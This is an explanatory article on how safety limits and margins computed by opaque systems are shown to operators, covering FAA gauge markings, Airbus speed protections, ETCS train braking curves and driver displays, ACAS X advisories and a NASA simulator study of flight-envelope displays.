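# How safety limits and margins computed by opaque systems are shown to human operators

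## Limits, margins and tools whose workings operators cannot see

A safety limit is a value that a machine should not exceed in operation, such as a top speed for an aircraft or a maximum pressure for a reactor. Engineers used to calculate each limit once and mark it on an instrument. Today a computer often keeps recalculating it from sensor readings while the machine is running, using a method that the pilot, train driver or control-room operator cannot follow. Most of the experience with displaying such limits comes from aviation, rail, nuclear power and electricity grids, and most of the software behind these displays is conventional.

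Older aircraft engine gauges marked limits with a strip of paint. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, recommended a red line 0.05 inches wide and 0.30 inches long in its *Guidelines on the Marking of Aircraft Powerplant Instruments (Displays)* (1985). A pilot can read a line of that size from 28 inches away. Manufacturers could put the line on the cover glass if something kept the glass aligned with the dial. The edge of the line sat exactly on the limit, so an engine had reached its limit when the tip of the needle touched red.

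A limit line painted on a gauge cannot move when conditions change. Some engines have a minimum fuel pressure that varies, and for these the FAA advised placing the line at the highest of the possible minimums. This keeps the line safe in the worst case but makes it stricter than necessary the rest of the time. In the same guidelines, the FAA anticipated instruments with a separate mechanism that would move the marking to the current limit, so the crew would not have to combine readings from several gauges in their heads.

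Instruments that recalculate their limit marks in flight are now ordinary. Garmin's *Vne Adjusted for True Airspeed (Optional)* (2026), a page of documentation for a current cockpit display, describes one for aircraft whose true airspeed must stay below the never-exceed speed. The airspeed indicator shows indicated airspeed, which falls below true airspeed as the air thins. The display therefore calculates a reduced limit from altitude and temperature, and fills the gap between the reduced and original limits with solid red. For the slow end of the scale, the standards body ASTM (2021) uses the term "dynamic low-speed markings" for marks that change with flight condition. A moving mark lets the pilot use performance that a fixed line, set for the worst case, would rule out. However, the pilot can no longer check the mark just by comparing it with a number in the manual, as with a painted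 line.

### Limit, margin, protection, display, alert

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves the word "limit" for a value that must not be exceeded, and wants other names for values that merely prompt a closer look. Engineers also use "limit" for the point at which automation steps in, and the word includes that use here. Most computed limits fit what the IAEA's glossary calls a "derived limit", which is a limit on something measurable, set using a model so that staying within it should guarantee staying within another, more important limit. For example, a computer can use speed, weight, altitude and a model to estimate how close a structure is to failure, which no gauge measures directly.

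A margin is the distance between the present state and the limit. For an upper limit L and a present value x,

m = L − x,

and for a lower limit, such as the speed at which a wing stalls, the subtraction runs the other way. Dividing the margin by the rate at which it is shrinking gives a margin in time. That is often the more useful number, since ten knots is plenty in a slow drift and very little in a dive.

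Unlike a painted line, a computed limit L can change, so the margin can disappear while the needle showing x stands still. For example, an aircraft in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank needs twice the lift of straight flight, which raises its stall speed by a factor of the square root of two. If it stalls at 100 knots in straight flight and is flying at 150, its margin is 50 knots. In the turn, its stall speed is about 141 knots, so the margin falls to 9 at the same airspeed. This is why the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014) recommends that low-speed markings on airliners respond to load factor (the ratio of lift to weight) as well as to weight, flaps and landing gear.

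An automatic protection acts by itself to keep the system inside a limit. A display presents information for the operator to look at, either full-time (always visible) or part-time (shown on request or when conditions call for it). An alert is a visual, aural or tactile signal meant to draw the operator's attention to a condition. The FAA expects airliners to have markings that show the approach to a speed limit as well as alerts for passing it, such as the overspeed warning or the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column before a stall.

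### Three kinds of limit behind one red mark

A red mark can stand for a physical boundary, a certified boundary or an intervention point. The physical boundary is the value at which something breaks, melts, stalls or goes out of control. The certified boundary is the value a regulator has accepted and operators must respect. The intervention point is the value at which an automatic protection starts to act.

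On an airliner at high speed, the certified boundary, the physical boundary and the intervention point lie some way apart. The certified boundary is the maximum operating speed, VMO, or its Mach equivalent, MMO. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum operating limit speed*, pilots may not deliberately exceed it, and it must be far enough below the design dive speed that accidentally exceeding the dive speed is "highly improbable". Airbus designs and tests its aircraft to be safe up to the dive speed, so the physical boundary is at or above that speed. Airbus' *Tuning High Speed Protections* (2023) assures crews that inadvertently exceeding VMO will not cause loss of control or structural damage. According to SmartCockpit's training sheet *Airbus PFD Speed Indications*, the intervention point has its own symbol, which marks the speed 4 knots above VMO, or 0.006 above MMO, at which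 the overspeed warning occurs and the high speed protection becomes active. This point also depends on the aircraft's mode, because on fly-by-wire types, as Airbus explains, the protection stays inactive while the autopilot is engaged.

For nuclear reactors, under *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a safety limit protects the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. If a reactor exceeds one, the operating company must shut it down and may not restart it until the regulator agrees. Automatic protection must be set to correct the situation before the process reaches the safety limit, whereas the Airbus protection acts only once the aircraft is just past its certified boundary.

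The right response to exceeding a limit varies just as much. When an aircraft exceeds VMO, Airbus wants crews to apply the procedure without overreacting and to leave the autopilot engaged. When a reactor exceeds its safety limit, it has to stop operating for the time being. An operator who knows only that a mark is red cannot tell which response is right.

A certified limit marks the edge of what the analysts examined, though it is also easy to misread as the exact point where danger begins. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 pounds per square inch, the licence will contain a limit of 1325. A plant slightly above that limit may be sound, but nobody has shown that it is.

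One mark can show different certified limits at different times. On an Airbus speed scale, the lower end of a red and black strip marks the maximum speed. Airbus defines this as VMO or MMO with flaps and landing gear retracted, the flap limit with only the flaps extended, the landing-gear limit with only the gear extended, and the lower of those two limits with both extended. The strip looks the same in every case, so a pilot who extends the flaps sees it move but has to remember that the limit now concerns a different part of the aircraft.

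### Three sources of opacity

A tool is opaque to an operator when the operator cannot check or reconstruct its output in the time available, even if its designers understand it completely. Opacity has at least three sources, which call for different remedies.

Some tools follow explicit rules that are too complex for an operator to follow in real time. A train's onboard computer, for instance, calculates a braking limit from written formulas that include speed, gradient and brake performance. Others look up their output in a table that an optimisation procedure filled in beforehand, as newer collision-avoidance systems for aircraft do. Others rely on a model fitted to data, such as a neural network that estimates from past disturbances how close a power grid is to instability.

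A driver with a few seconds to act cannot inspect the reasoning behind a limit, whether it comes from a written formula, an optimised table or a learned model. The three differ in what an engineer can find out during design or after the event. An engineer can retrace a written formula line by line and find the term that made the limit drop. An entry in an optimised table has no such steps to retrace. It was selected because it scored better than the alternatives under the probabilities and costs that the designers chose, so anyone who disputes the entry has to dispute those choices. An engineer can test a learned model's output against known cases and check which inputs change it, but the system may not contain a stated reason for the output. A truthful explanation is therefore easiest to display for written rules and hardest for learned models.

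Complexity alone worried regulators long before learned models arrived. The FAA notes that it has required some aircraft with complex speed-selection algorithms to display the automation's target speed so that the crew could monitor the system. Pilots can then check that speed against common sense, which may often be enough even though they still cannot see how the algorithm chose it.

### From sensor to action

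A safe response depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. A sensor takes a measurement, a calculation turns it into a limit, a comparison with the present state gives a margin, a display shows the result, and an operator reads it and acts. Lee and Seppelt argue in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that designers tend to stop at sensors, algorithms and actuators, and that they need to specify the feedback to the operator with the same care.

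A faulty sensor can feed wrong values to every system that uses its readings. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes the 2009 crash of a Boeing 737 at Amsterdam. The crew knew that one radio altimeter had failed but did not realise that its readings still went to the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. The aircraft slowed until it stalled.

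The calculation can be wrong even when every sensor works. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, traces automation failures to faulty set-up, inaccurate input data and malfunctioning algorithms, and asks that users be able to tell a set-up error from bad input. The three look alike to the operator. If a crew enters too low a weight, a computer that is working correctly will produce too low a stall speed.

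A limit can also be computed correctly from a model that doesn't match the day's conditions. Lee and Seppelt mention flight-planning systems that lead pilots to very poor decisions because the software treats the weather forecast as fact. Margins also pose a timing problem. Without smoothing, the low-speed marking jitters with every gust and distracts the pilot, but heavy smoothing makes it lag behind a real loss of margin. The FAA asks manufacturers to settle this compromise with flight tests during manoeuvres and in turbulence.

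The worst display failure is wrong information that looks right. The FAA calls information misleading when it is incorrect and the crew does not detect this because it appears credible in the circumstances. Information does not count as misleading if a monitor catches and flags the error, or if the error is obvious. Lee and Seppelt describe a misleading display in their account of the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. When the ship lost its satellite positioning signal, the system switched to estimating position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course, with nothing to indicate that the quality of the data had changed.

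Operators can misjudge a correct display or receive competing instructions. Feary and Roth describe how, before the mid-air collision near Überlingen in 2002, the onboard collision-avoidance system and a human controller gave conflicting instructions, and following the controller turned out to be the error. Lee and Seppelt report that trust in automation changes gradually, stays low for some time after poor performance even when performance has recovered, and can depend on the colours and layout of the interface. Operators can also misjudge how strongly to respond. Airbus, for example, warns crews against overreacting to an overspeed.

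### Who acts on the limit

Anyone who designs or approves such a system has to decide whether to show a computed limit and, if so, how. Both decisions depend on whether the operator or the machine has to act when the margin runs out.

If the operator has to act, the display must leave enough time to do so. If a pressure is rising at a rate r and whoever responds needs a time t, the response must begin at least r × t below the limit, plus any allowance for overshoot. At 2 units per second, an automatic system that reacts in half a second needs a margin of 1 unit, while a person who takes 20 seconds to notice, decide and act needs 40 units. The threshold therefore depends on who acts. The US Code of Federal Regulations specifies automatic protection for reactors but allows the protective action at fuel reprocessing plants to be "either automatic or manual".

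If the machine acts on a limit itself, constantly displaying that limit may help the operator little and may tempt people to interfere. Airbus tells crews that they need not rush to take over manually at VMO, the maximum operating speed, because the autopilot can handle most overspeeds in cruise. For similar reasons, the FAA accepted certain engine displays that did not always show one rotor's speed, once electronic controls could keep that speed within its limit.

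In that case, the operator needs to know about the protection itself. Under the FAA's automation standard, a system should give users enough information to stay aware of its mode, intent, function and output, and should notify them when it fails or degrades. Airbus cockpits partly meet this need with the symbol for high speed protection, which, according to SmartCockpit, disappears in the flight-control modes where the protection is unavailable. But a missing symbol is easy to overlook, and when it disappears, the pilot again becomes responsible for staying within the limit.

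The Amsterdam crash is the strongest argument against hiding a value from operators just because an automated system handles it. The autothrottle was using a false height, and the crew could have caught the error only if they could see that height and connect it in time to what the autothrottle was doing.

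## How a train computes a braking limit and what the driver is shown

A high-speed train needs several kilometres to stop, so its driver has to start braking long before the stopping point comes into view. On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on the train calculates where braking must begin and shows the driver a maximum speed that falls as the stopping point approaches. If the driver does not slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes. The speed that triggers this braking appears on the display only when the train is going too fast.

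On lines with conventional signals, the warning signal stands in a fixed place, so a train with weak brakes has to run more slowly than the others. Under ETCS, according to the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), trains instead keep to the line speed, and the place where each begins braking depends on how well it brakes. In normal running, the driver follows the display and doesn't need to look for signals beside the track. The driver therefore has no fixed landmark for checking the computer's braking point.

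Early ETCS specifications set out the principles of the braking calculation but no common method, so computers from different suppliers produced different braking distances for the same type of train. Trains that crossed borders also had to carry several national braking curves. The railways and their suppliers took more than ten years to agree on one method. The European Railway Agency describes that method as it stood in version 3.6.0 of the specification.

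### The emergency braking curve

Equipment on the track sends the train the location of its next target, which is either a stopping point or the start of a lower speed limit, and the slopes on the way there. The computer works backwards from the target. For each distance, it finds the highest speed from which the emergency brake could still slow the train in time. Engineers call the result the emergency brake deceleration curve. With a constant deceleration A, the highest safe speed at a distance d before a stopping point is

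v = √(2Ad),

which gives a parabola. Brakes slow a train more at some speeds than at others, and slopes change along the line, so the computer joins several of these arcs together. On each arc, A is the deceleration guaranteed by the brakes plus the effect of the slope, which is negative downhill.

The guaranteed deceleration is lower than the one engineers measure on a healthy train in good conditions. For trains whose make-up is known in advance, the computer uses

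guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × Kdry × [Kwet + w × (1 − Kwet)].

The dry-rail factor, Kdry, allows for worn or uneven brake parts and for components that fail. Engineers can estimate it by simulating very many emergency stops and choosing a value low enough that, with a given level of confidence, real braking will be at least as strong as calculated. The wet-rail factor, Kwet, allows for the grip that wheels lose on wet rails. Nobody has a good statistical model of wet-rail braking, so this factor comes from field tests. The weight w, between 0 and 1, lets a railway reduce the effect of the wet-rail factor where grip is usually better than in those tests.

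For example, if a train has a nominal deceleration of 1.0 m/s², a dry factor of 0.80, a wet factor of 0.893 and a weight of 0, its guaranteed deceleration is 1.0 × 0.80 × 0.893 = 0.714 m/s². A downhill slope of 10 metres per kilometre reduces this by about 0.098 m/s², to about 0.62 m/s². At that rate, the train needs about 5.6 km to stop from 300 km/h, compared with about 3.5 km at the nominal rate on level track.

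The weight w can move the braking point a long way even when the train and its brakes stay the same. If the railway sets w to 1, the wet-rail factor drops out, the remaining deceleration rises to 0.70 m/s² and the braking distance shrinks by nearly 700 m.

The company that runs the train supplies both correction factors, and the infrastructure manager, which runs the track, chooses the weight and the confidence level. The default settings in the European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) are the most cautious available, with a weight of 0 and a confidence level of 99.9999999 per cent. At that confidence level, a train would brake more weakly than assumed in at most one in a billion emergency stops on dry rails.

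That confidence level applies to the brakes, not the computer. ETCS equipment has a separate safety target for commanding the brakes when it should, which is a tolerable rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours. The European Railway Agency warns that people often confuse the two. A computer could meet its target and still apply the brakes too late on a train whose brakes are weaker than recorded in its data.

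### When the train's make-up varies

Freight trains and many passenger trains change their make-up between journeys, so nobody can store a braking profile for each combination. Instead, the driver or whoever prepares the train enters the braked weight percentage, a standard measure of a train's braking power relative to its weight. The computer converts this percentage into a deceleration profile using a formula validated against braking tests on many types of train. The European Railway Agency calls the resulting figures "pure mathematical artefacts without any physical meaning".

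The infrastructure manager then multiplies the converted profile by correction factors for speed and train length, which it can use to fit the curves to the signalling already on the line. As a result, the reliability of the curve is no longer known and may differ between types of train. The railways failed to agree on default values for these factors, although they had agreed on defaults for trains with stored profiles.

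The choice of method alone can change the limit considerably. The European Railway Agency calculated the distance from the first braking indication to the stop for one three-coach passenger train at 160 km/h on the same slope. The distance was 2,107 m using stored braking data and 2,464 m using the braked weight percentage. A driver who received the indication 357 m earlier one day than another could not tell that the train's brakes were unchanged.

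Even software specialists find the braking calculation difficult. openETCS's *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools*, which selects parts of the ETCS specification for comparing modelling software, calls the braking curves a "big challenge for formal models". A driver cannot reproduce the result while driving, so the ETCS computer is opaque to the driver.

### Five limits before the curve

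The emergency brake needs time to build up force, so the computer has to act before the train reaches the curve. It calculates the intervention point several times per second, using worst-case assumptions. It allows for error in the measured speed and, if the train is accelerating, for the speed it will gain before the brake takes effect. The other limits lie further back to leave the driver time to act.

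The tool handbook contains a sample calculation for a train approaching a stop at 160 km/h. The European Railway Agency gives these distances from the target:

| Limit | What happens when the train crosses it | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display invites the driver to brake | 1,745 m |
| Permitted speed | The display shows that the train is too fast | 1,364 m |
| Warning | A further warning sounds | 1,275 m |
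| Service brake intervention | The computer applies the ordinary brake | 1,186 m |
| Emergency brake intervention | The computer applies the emergency brake | 1,098 m |

At 160 km/h (about 44 metres per second), the driver has about 8.6 seconds between the indication and the permitted speed limit, another 2 seconds before the warning, and 2 more before the computer brakes. Service brake intervention is optional and is meant to make emergency braking rarer, because emergency braking can damage the train and the track.

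For a train without service brake intervention, a simplified version of the calculation shows how the distances add up. If v is the speed, b the time that the emergency brake needs to build up and A the remaining deceleration, then

emergency intervention distance = bv + v² / 2A.

The permitted speed limit lies further from the target by 4v, the distance the train covers at speed v in the 4 seconds the driver gets to react. For a typical passenger train, the indication lies another 9v beyond that. Trains with slow brakes need an earlier indication. In one of the European Railway Agency's freight examples, it comes 19.7 seconds before the permitted speed limit instead of 9.

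Version 4 of the specification kept these five limits. The calculation in the tool handbook, which follows version 4.0.0, still derives all of them from the emergency braking curve. The handbook also covers a mode called supervised manoeuvre, in which the locomotive may have vehicles in front of it. The exact position of the front of the train is then uncertain, so the computer moves the limits to allow for this. Among the other changes that came with version 4, RSSB's *ERTMS/ETCS DMI National Requirements*, a British standard for the driver's display, dropped its references to Level 3 because that operating level is no longer part of ETCS.

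### A train at 300 km/h

In the European Railway Agency's high-speed example, a passenger train runs at 300 km/h down a slope of 10 per mille. The railway has chosen the most cautious confidence level and applies the full wet-rail factor. The braking indication appears 7,513 m before the stop. The train covers 750 m in the 9 seconds between the indication and the permitted speed limit, and 333 m in the next 4 seconds, after which the emergency brake comes on.

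That leaves 6,430 m between the intervention point and the stop. This distance has to allow for brake build-up time, speed measurement error, the slope and the safety factors, as well as the braking itself. Most of the system's margin is therefore in a part of the calculation that the driver never sees. The distance travelled during the driver's 13 seconds is only about a seventh of the total.

At 300 km/h, a train takes about 90 seconds to cover 7,513 m. The gap between trains must include this whole distance if each is to run at full speed without the train ahead triggering an early braking indication. Longer safety margins therefore reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

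### What the driver sees

A pointer on the display's speed dial shows the train's current speed. A coloured band around the dial, called the circular speed gauge, ends in a hook at the maximum speed. The European Railway Agency's *Permitted speed* defines this maximum as the highest speed at which a train can run without an ETCS warning or brake intervention. Next to the dial, a bar and a number show the distance to the target.

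The colours and sounds depend on how close the train is to intervention. In European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers, the sequence for a train that has to brake runs as follows:

- While the train keeps within the permitted speed, the pointer is yellow, and so is the band between the target speed and the permitted speed.
- When the train exceeds the permitted speed, a sound plays and the pointer turns orange. An orange band appears between the permitted speed and the intervention speed.
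- When the train passes the warning limit, a second sound plays continuously.
- When the train exceeds the intervention speed, the computer brakes, and the pointer and the extra band turn red.

The display shows the intervention speed only once the driver has exceeded the permitted speed and has a few seconds left to avoid automatic braking.

Some versions of ETCS also delay showing the driver that the permitted speed is falling. While the train is well below the permitted speed, the hook stays at the line's ordinary speed limit. The European Railway Agency illustrates this with a train approaching a restriction to 60 km/h on a line with a limit of 140. The hook still points to 140 after the permitted speed has begun to fall. Once the train's speed is close enough to the permitted speed, the hook shows the true value, first 110 and later 95. The information about the target then stays visible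 until the train reaches it, even if the driver slows down a lot.

This keeps the dial simple for a driver who is already going slowly, but the gap between the pointer and the hook does not always show the true margin. If the driver sees a large gap and accelerates, the limit may suddenly drop to the train's speed.

In the same versions, national settings also determine whether the driver sees a countdown to the braking indication, and whether a yellow line marks the indication point on the plan of the track ahead. The gauge disappears in several modes, including shunting and "on sight", in which the driver has to be ready to stop for obstacles. The driver therefore has to check the mode symbol before concluding anything from a missing mark.

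Newer versions also allow automatic driving, in which a separate system controls traction and braking to keep to the timetable. ETCS still enforces the speed and distance limits, and the driving system cannot command the emergency brake.

### Why the intervention speed stays hidden

According to the European Railway Agency, the display is mainly meant to get the driver to keep the train as close as possible to the permitted speed. This is a plausible reason for hiding the intervention speed. If both speeds were always visible, some drivers might treat the higher one as the real limit and use up the seconds meant for correcting mistakes. With a single mark, the driver also knows what speed to aim for without comparing two values.

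Showing only the permitted speed at first also suits the division of labour, since the driver has to act on that speed and the computer acts on the intervention speed. Once the train exceeds the permitted speed, the display adds the intervention speed, because the driver now needs to know how much room is left before the computer intervenes. The speed scale on Airbus aircraft, by contrast, normally keeps the intervention point in view.

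The hidden range is fairly small. With the 0.62 m/s² deceleration from the earlier example, a brake that takes 2.5 seconds to build up and no speed measurement error, a train 4,000 m from its stop has a permitted speed of about 239 km/h, and the computer would intervene at about 247 km/h. A permanent second mark would show only about 8 km/h of extra room, which drivers are not supposed to use.

More importantly, the driver sees the result of the calculation but not the reasons for it. An early braking indication can come from weak brakes, a cautious national setting, an error in the train data or a steep slope ahead. The display shows the slopes ahead in some modes and has a symbol for slippery rails. But showing the intervention speed would not help a driver identify the other causes, since the same inputs determine both speeds. If the driver entered the wrong braked weight percentage, both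 speeds would be wrong but would still look consistent with each other.

The driver also cannot call up a complete curve of the falling permitted speed against distance. The European Railway Agency points out that the computer never calculates the whole curve, only where the limit lies for the train's current speed.

### The dispute over cautious curves

The Czech signalling company AŽD argues that the limits are stricter than necessary for trains that are already braking. According to AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves*, the company's specialists in automatic driving asked whether ETCS would intervene if a train was braking gently but firmly enough to stop 30 m short of its target. AŽD analysed the question with the Czech Railway Research Institute and concluded that ETCS could intervene in that case.

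Two assumptions in the calculation cause the problem. The first is that the train keeps its present speed until the emergency brake takes hold, even if it is slowing down. The second is that the emergency brake needs its full build-up time, even if the driver has already applied the brakes.

Suppose a freight train is slowing at 0.3 m/s² and will stop 30 m before its target. Its emergency brake takes 12 seconds to build up and then slows the train by at least 0.6 m/s². At 36 km/h (10 m/s), the train needs 167 m to stop and has 197 m left. But the computer calculates that emergency braking would take 203 m: 120 m at constant speed while the brake builds up, and 83 m to stop after that. Because 203 m is more than the distance left, the computer applies the emergency brake, even though the train would have stopped in time without it.

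A driver who brakes smoothly and sufficiently can therefore still end up in an emergency stop. After that, the driver may start to brake earlier or harder than necessary, which lengthens the journey. AŽD is most concerned about trains that have to stop close to the end of their permitted route, such as a passenger train at a platform there or a long freight train that has to clear the points behind it.

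To work around an overly cautious braking limit, a railway can set a release speed, often a low value such as 30 km/h, up to which a train may approach the stopping point without the braking curve forcing it to stop. The driver can also select an override. In both cases ETCS supervises the train less closely and the driver carries more of the responsibility. Such a limit can therefore make operation less safe if people have to bypass it to do their work.

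AŽD proposes that the computer should take the train's actual deceleration into account and not intervene as long as the train is slowing down enough. The company's supporting calculations and simulations show that unnecessary interventions can happen, but they don't measure how often drivers experience them. The first release of the version 4 specifications kept the earlier approach instead.

There is a safety argument for keeping it. In the freight train example, suppose the computer relied on the driver's braking and the driver released the brake at 36 km/h. Even if the computer reacted at once, the train could need 203 m to stop, with only 197 m left. The proposal's safety therefore depends on the train continuing to brake as it is now, unless the proposal adds an extra allowance for the moment when the braking weakens.

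## How aircraft show the distance to a limit, and how pilots fly near it

A train driver under ETCS follows one falling speed limit, but a pilot has to stay within several limits at once. An airliner can fly too slowly or too fast, bank too steeply or pitch up too far. These limits also depend on one another. For example, a steeper bank raises the minimum speed. The flight envelope is the whole range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Cockpit displays show the envelope as marks on separate scales, so a pilot near a limit may still have to work out how the marks are connected.

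SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022), a summary of measures against loss of control, lists features that new airliner designs should have. They include red-striped and amber bands on the airspeed scale, a pitch limit indication, and marks for the bank angle at which the aircraft starts to buffet (shake as it nears a stall).

### Bands on the airspeed scale

On an airliner's main flight display, the airspeed scale runs vertically, with a red-striped band at each end. The pilot can read the margin in knots from the gap between the current speed and the red. The amber bands next to the red are harder to interpret because the upper and lower ones mean different things.

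*Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, by Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, describes a typical arrangement. The top of the lower amber band marks the lowest speed at which the aircraft can bank 35 degrees without stalling, so a pilot inside that band can still fly straight but has to turn more gently. The bottom of the upper amber band marks the highest speed at which the pilot may extend the flaps to the next setting. A pilot inside that band is in no danger as long as the flaps stay where they are.

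In level flight, a 35-degree bank raises the stall speed by about 10.5 per cent. If an aircraft stalls at 140 knots in straight flight, its lower amber band therefore extends to about 155 knots.

Conventional displays take these speeds from a stored table. In the simulator that Lombaerts and colleagues used, the table depended only on the flap setting, so ice on the wings did not move the bands. If ice removes a fifth of the maximum lift, a stall speed of 140 knots rises to about 157. A pilot flying at 155 knots would then appear to have enough speed for a 35-degree turn but would be too slow to fly even straight without stalling.

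The red at the top of the speed scale also has a hidden margin, which varies with the flap setting. On the same simulated airliner, the flaps retract automatically if the aircraft goes too fast for them. With flaps at setting 1, the red begins at 240 knots and the flaps retract at 278, a margin of 38 knots. At setting 15, the red begins at 210 knots and the flaps retract at 220, a margin of only 10.

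Pilots also have to work out which way to move the stick. In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback in Flight Envelope Protection Through Visual Display Indications*, De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues (2023) point out that a large red mark at the top of the speed scale could suggest lowering the nose, which makes the aircraft go faster. They accepted this flaw in their design because Airbus pilots already know a scale that works the same way.

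### Pitch, bank and engine limits

A pitch limit mark shows how far the pilot can raise the nose before the wings stall. Wings stall at a particular angle of attack, which is the angle at which they meet the oncoming air, so

pitch limit = flight path angle + stall angle of attack.

If the wings stall at an angle of attack of 15 degrees, the mark is at 18 degrees nose-up in a 3-degree climb and at 12 degrees in a 3-degree descent. The gap between the aircraft symbol and the mark shows how much the angle of attack can increase before the wings stall. The pilot doesn't have to allow for weight, as they would with a fixed stall speed. However, the mark is only as accurate as the stall angle used to calculate it, and ice makes the wings stall at a lower angle.

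Marks on the bank scale save the pilot a different calculation. In level flight, the steepest bank the wings can support is given by

cos φ = (stall speed / current speed)².

In the NASA simulator's aircraft model, this limit was 70 degrees at 222 knots, 45 degrees at 161 knots and almost zero at 142. As the aircraft slows, the red marks on the bank scale move inwards to show the lower limit, so the pilot doesn't have to work it out from the speed.

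A helicopter's turbine engine has limits on torque, temperature and gas generator speed, each with its own red line. Which limit the pilot reaches first depends on altitude and air temperature. A first limit indicator converts all three readings to a common scale and shows only the one nearest its limit. If torque is at 88 per cent of its limit, temperature at 93 and gas generator speed at 90, the pointer shows 93.

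The pilot then watches one margin instead of three, but can't see the other two. The nearest limit is not always the one the engine will reach first. If the pilot demands more power and torque rises toward its limit faster than temperature does, torque can become the nearest limit, and the pointer starts to move at a different rate.

### Which protected limits have a mark

On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can override inputs that would take the aircraft past a limit. When everything works, an Airbus A320 flies in normal law, with protections for angle of attack, load factor, speed and bank. After some failures it switches to alternate law, in which it can lose the angle-of-attack protection and stall, as Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, did.

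The A320's main flight display doesn't treat these limits equally:

| Limit | Mark on the display |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | None of its own; in normal law, the speed scale shows where the protection begins |
| Low speed | Minimum speed on the speed scale |
| High speed | Red-striped band and protection symbol on the speed scale |
| Bank | Marks at 67 degrees on the bank scale |
| Load factor | None |

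The bank marks show the outer limit, but the aircraft starts to intervene at 33 degrees. If the pilot lets go of the stick beyond that angle, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees.

Leaving out the load factor makes some sense, since the computers keep it within bounds even in the form of alternate law that the Delft researchers studied. Its limits also change, from −1 and 2.5 g with flaps retracted to 0 and 2 g with flaps extended. Leaving out angle of attack is harder to justify, because in alternate law the pilot has to prevent the stall, but the mark for the protection is gone and only the one for minimum speed remains.

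### An instruction instead of a margin

ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, gives the pilot instructions on how to move instead of showing how much room is left. When another aircraft comes too close, the system issues an advisory, such as an instruction to climb or stop descending. The vertical speed scale shows the speeds to avoid in red and the speeds to fly in green.

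The advisory comes from a table that engineers compute in advance. They describe an encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until they are close to each other horizontally. The engineers then assign costs, with a very high cost for a near collision and small ones for alerting the crew or reversing an earlier advisory. An optimisation method called dynamic programming works backwards from the end of the encounter. For each state s and each possible advisory a, it calculates the expected total cost

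Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′, and the last term is the lowest cost available from s′. In flight, the sensors can't measure the state exactly, so the computer averages each advisory's cost over the likely states and selects the advisory with the lowest average.

Suppose engineers assign a penalty of 1 to an alert and 10,000 to a collision. If an alert would cut the probability of a collision from 0.0005 to 0.0001, it would lower the expected collision penalty by 4. That is more than the alert's own penalty of 1, so the system would issue it. If the engineers had set the collision penalty at 1,000, the same alert would lower the expected penalty by only 0.4, and the system would not issue it.

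The edge of the red band is not a physical boundary like a stall speed. The pilot only has to bring the needle into the green, which suits a decision that has to be made in seconds. But the pilot can't see whether the advisory was much better or only slightly better than the alternatives.

### Calculating the envelope in flight

Lombaerts and colleagues had a computer recalculate the envelope from the aircraft's own sensors to keep the speed bands up to date. The computer first estimates lift and drag by fitting a simplified model of flight to recent measurements. It then tests many combinations of speed and flight path angle, and keeps those the aircraft can hold steadily with the available thrust and angle of attack. Finally, it adds conditions that the aircraft can't hold but can enter and leave safely. The three steps took about 20 milliseconds, 80 milliseconds and 2 seconds on a laptop.

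The result is an area of steady flight on a graph of speed against flight path angle, but each cockpit scale shows only one of these quantities. The speed marks therefore apply only at the current flight path angle, and the flight path angle marks apply only at the current speed. If the aircraft leaves that area, there may be no valid speed at its current angle. The computer then calculates the marks for a nearby point inside the area, so they no longer describe the aircraft's exact condition.

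The marks on the vertical speed scale were new to pilots. In the upper amber zone, the aircraft loses speed even at full thrust, and in the lower one it gains speed even with the engines idling. Red means the aircraft could not return to steady flight within 5 seconds.

Twenty airline pilots, with an average of 14,700 flight hours, tested the displays in crews of two in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each crew flew the same difficult approaches with the conventional displays and with the new ones, and half the crews started with the new ones.

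In one landing approach, ice had built up on the wings. The crews saw a caution about the ice, but the speed bands on the conventional displays did not change. With these displays, six of the ten crews went past the recalculated limits without realising it. They did not necessarily stall, because the limits included a buffer of 2 degrees of angle of attack. With the new displays, crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and kept significantly larger margins.

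On the second approach, a fault in the stabiliser, the movable part of the tail that balances the aircraft, pushed the nose up. The pilots had to hold it down with the elevators, which have a limited range. The researchers calculated that a fault of this size could reduce the maximum speed for level flight from 180 to 100 metres per second. During a go-around (an abandoned landing), six crews kept a larger margin of elevator movement with the new displays, three kept a smaller one, and one crew's margin hardly changed.

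The researchers had not explained the faults to the pilots, to test whether the marks were intuitive. Only a few pilots understood why the maximum speed had dropped. Others were puzzled, and one crew thought the reduced limit was a software error. A pilot who suspects a software error may ignore a correct limit, so a mark that moves for an unfamiliar reason may need an explanation next to it.

The experiment leaves the benefit uncertain. The new displays also predicted the flight path and gave alerts based on that prediction, some as early as 45 seconds before a conflict, so the wider margins may not come from the marks alone. The researchers also measured speed margins against the same calculated limits they showed the crews, so crews who followed the marks would have done well even if the calculation was somewhat wrong. The calculation took the stall angle as known, but on a real aircraft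 with ice the computer would have to estimate how far that angle had fallen.

### Limits that pilots can feel

In older aircraft, cables connected the stick to the control surfaces, so the pilot could feel what an automatic protection was doing. The Airbus sidestick has no such connection. Researchers at Delft University of Technology therefore built a motorised stick that lets the pilot feel the limits through touch, called haptic feedback.

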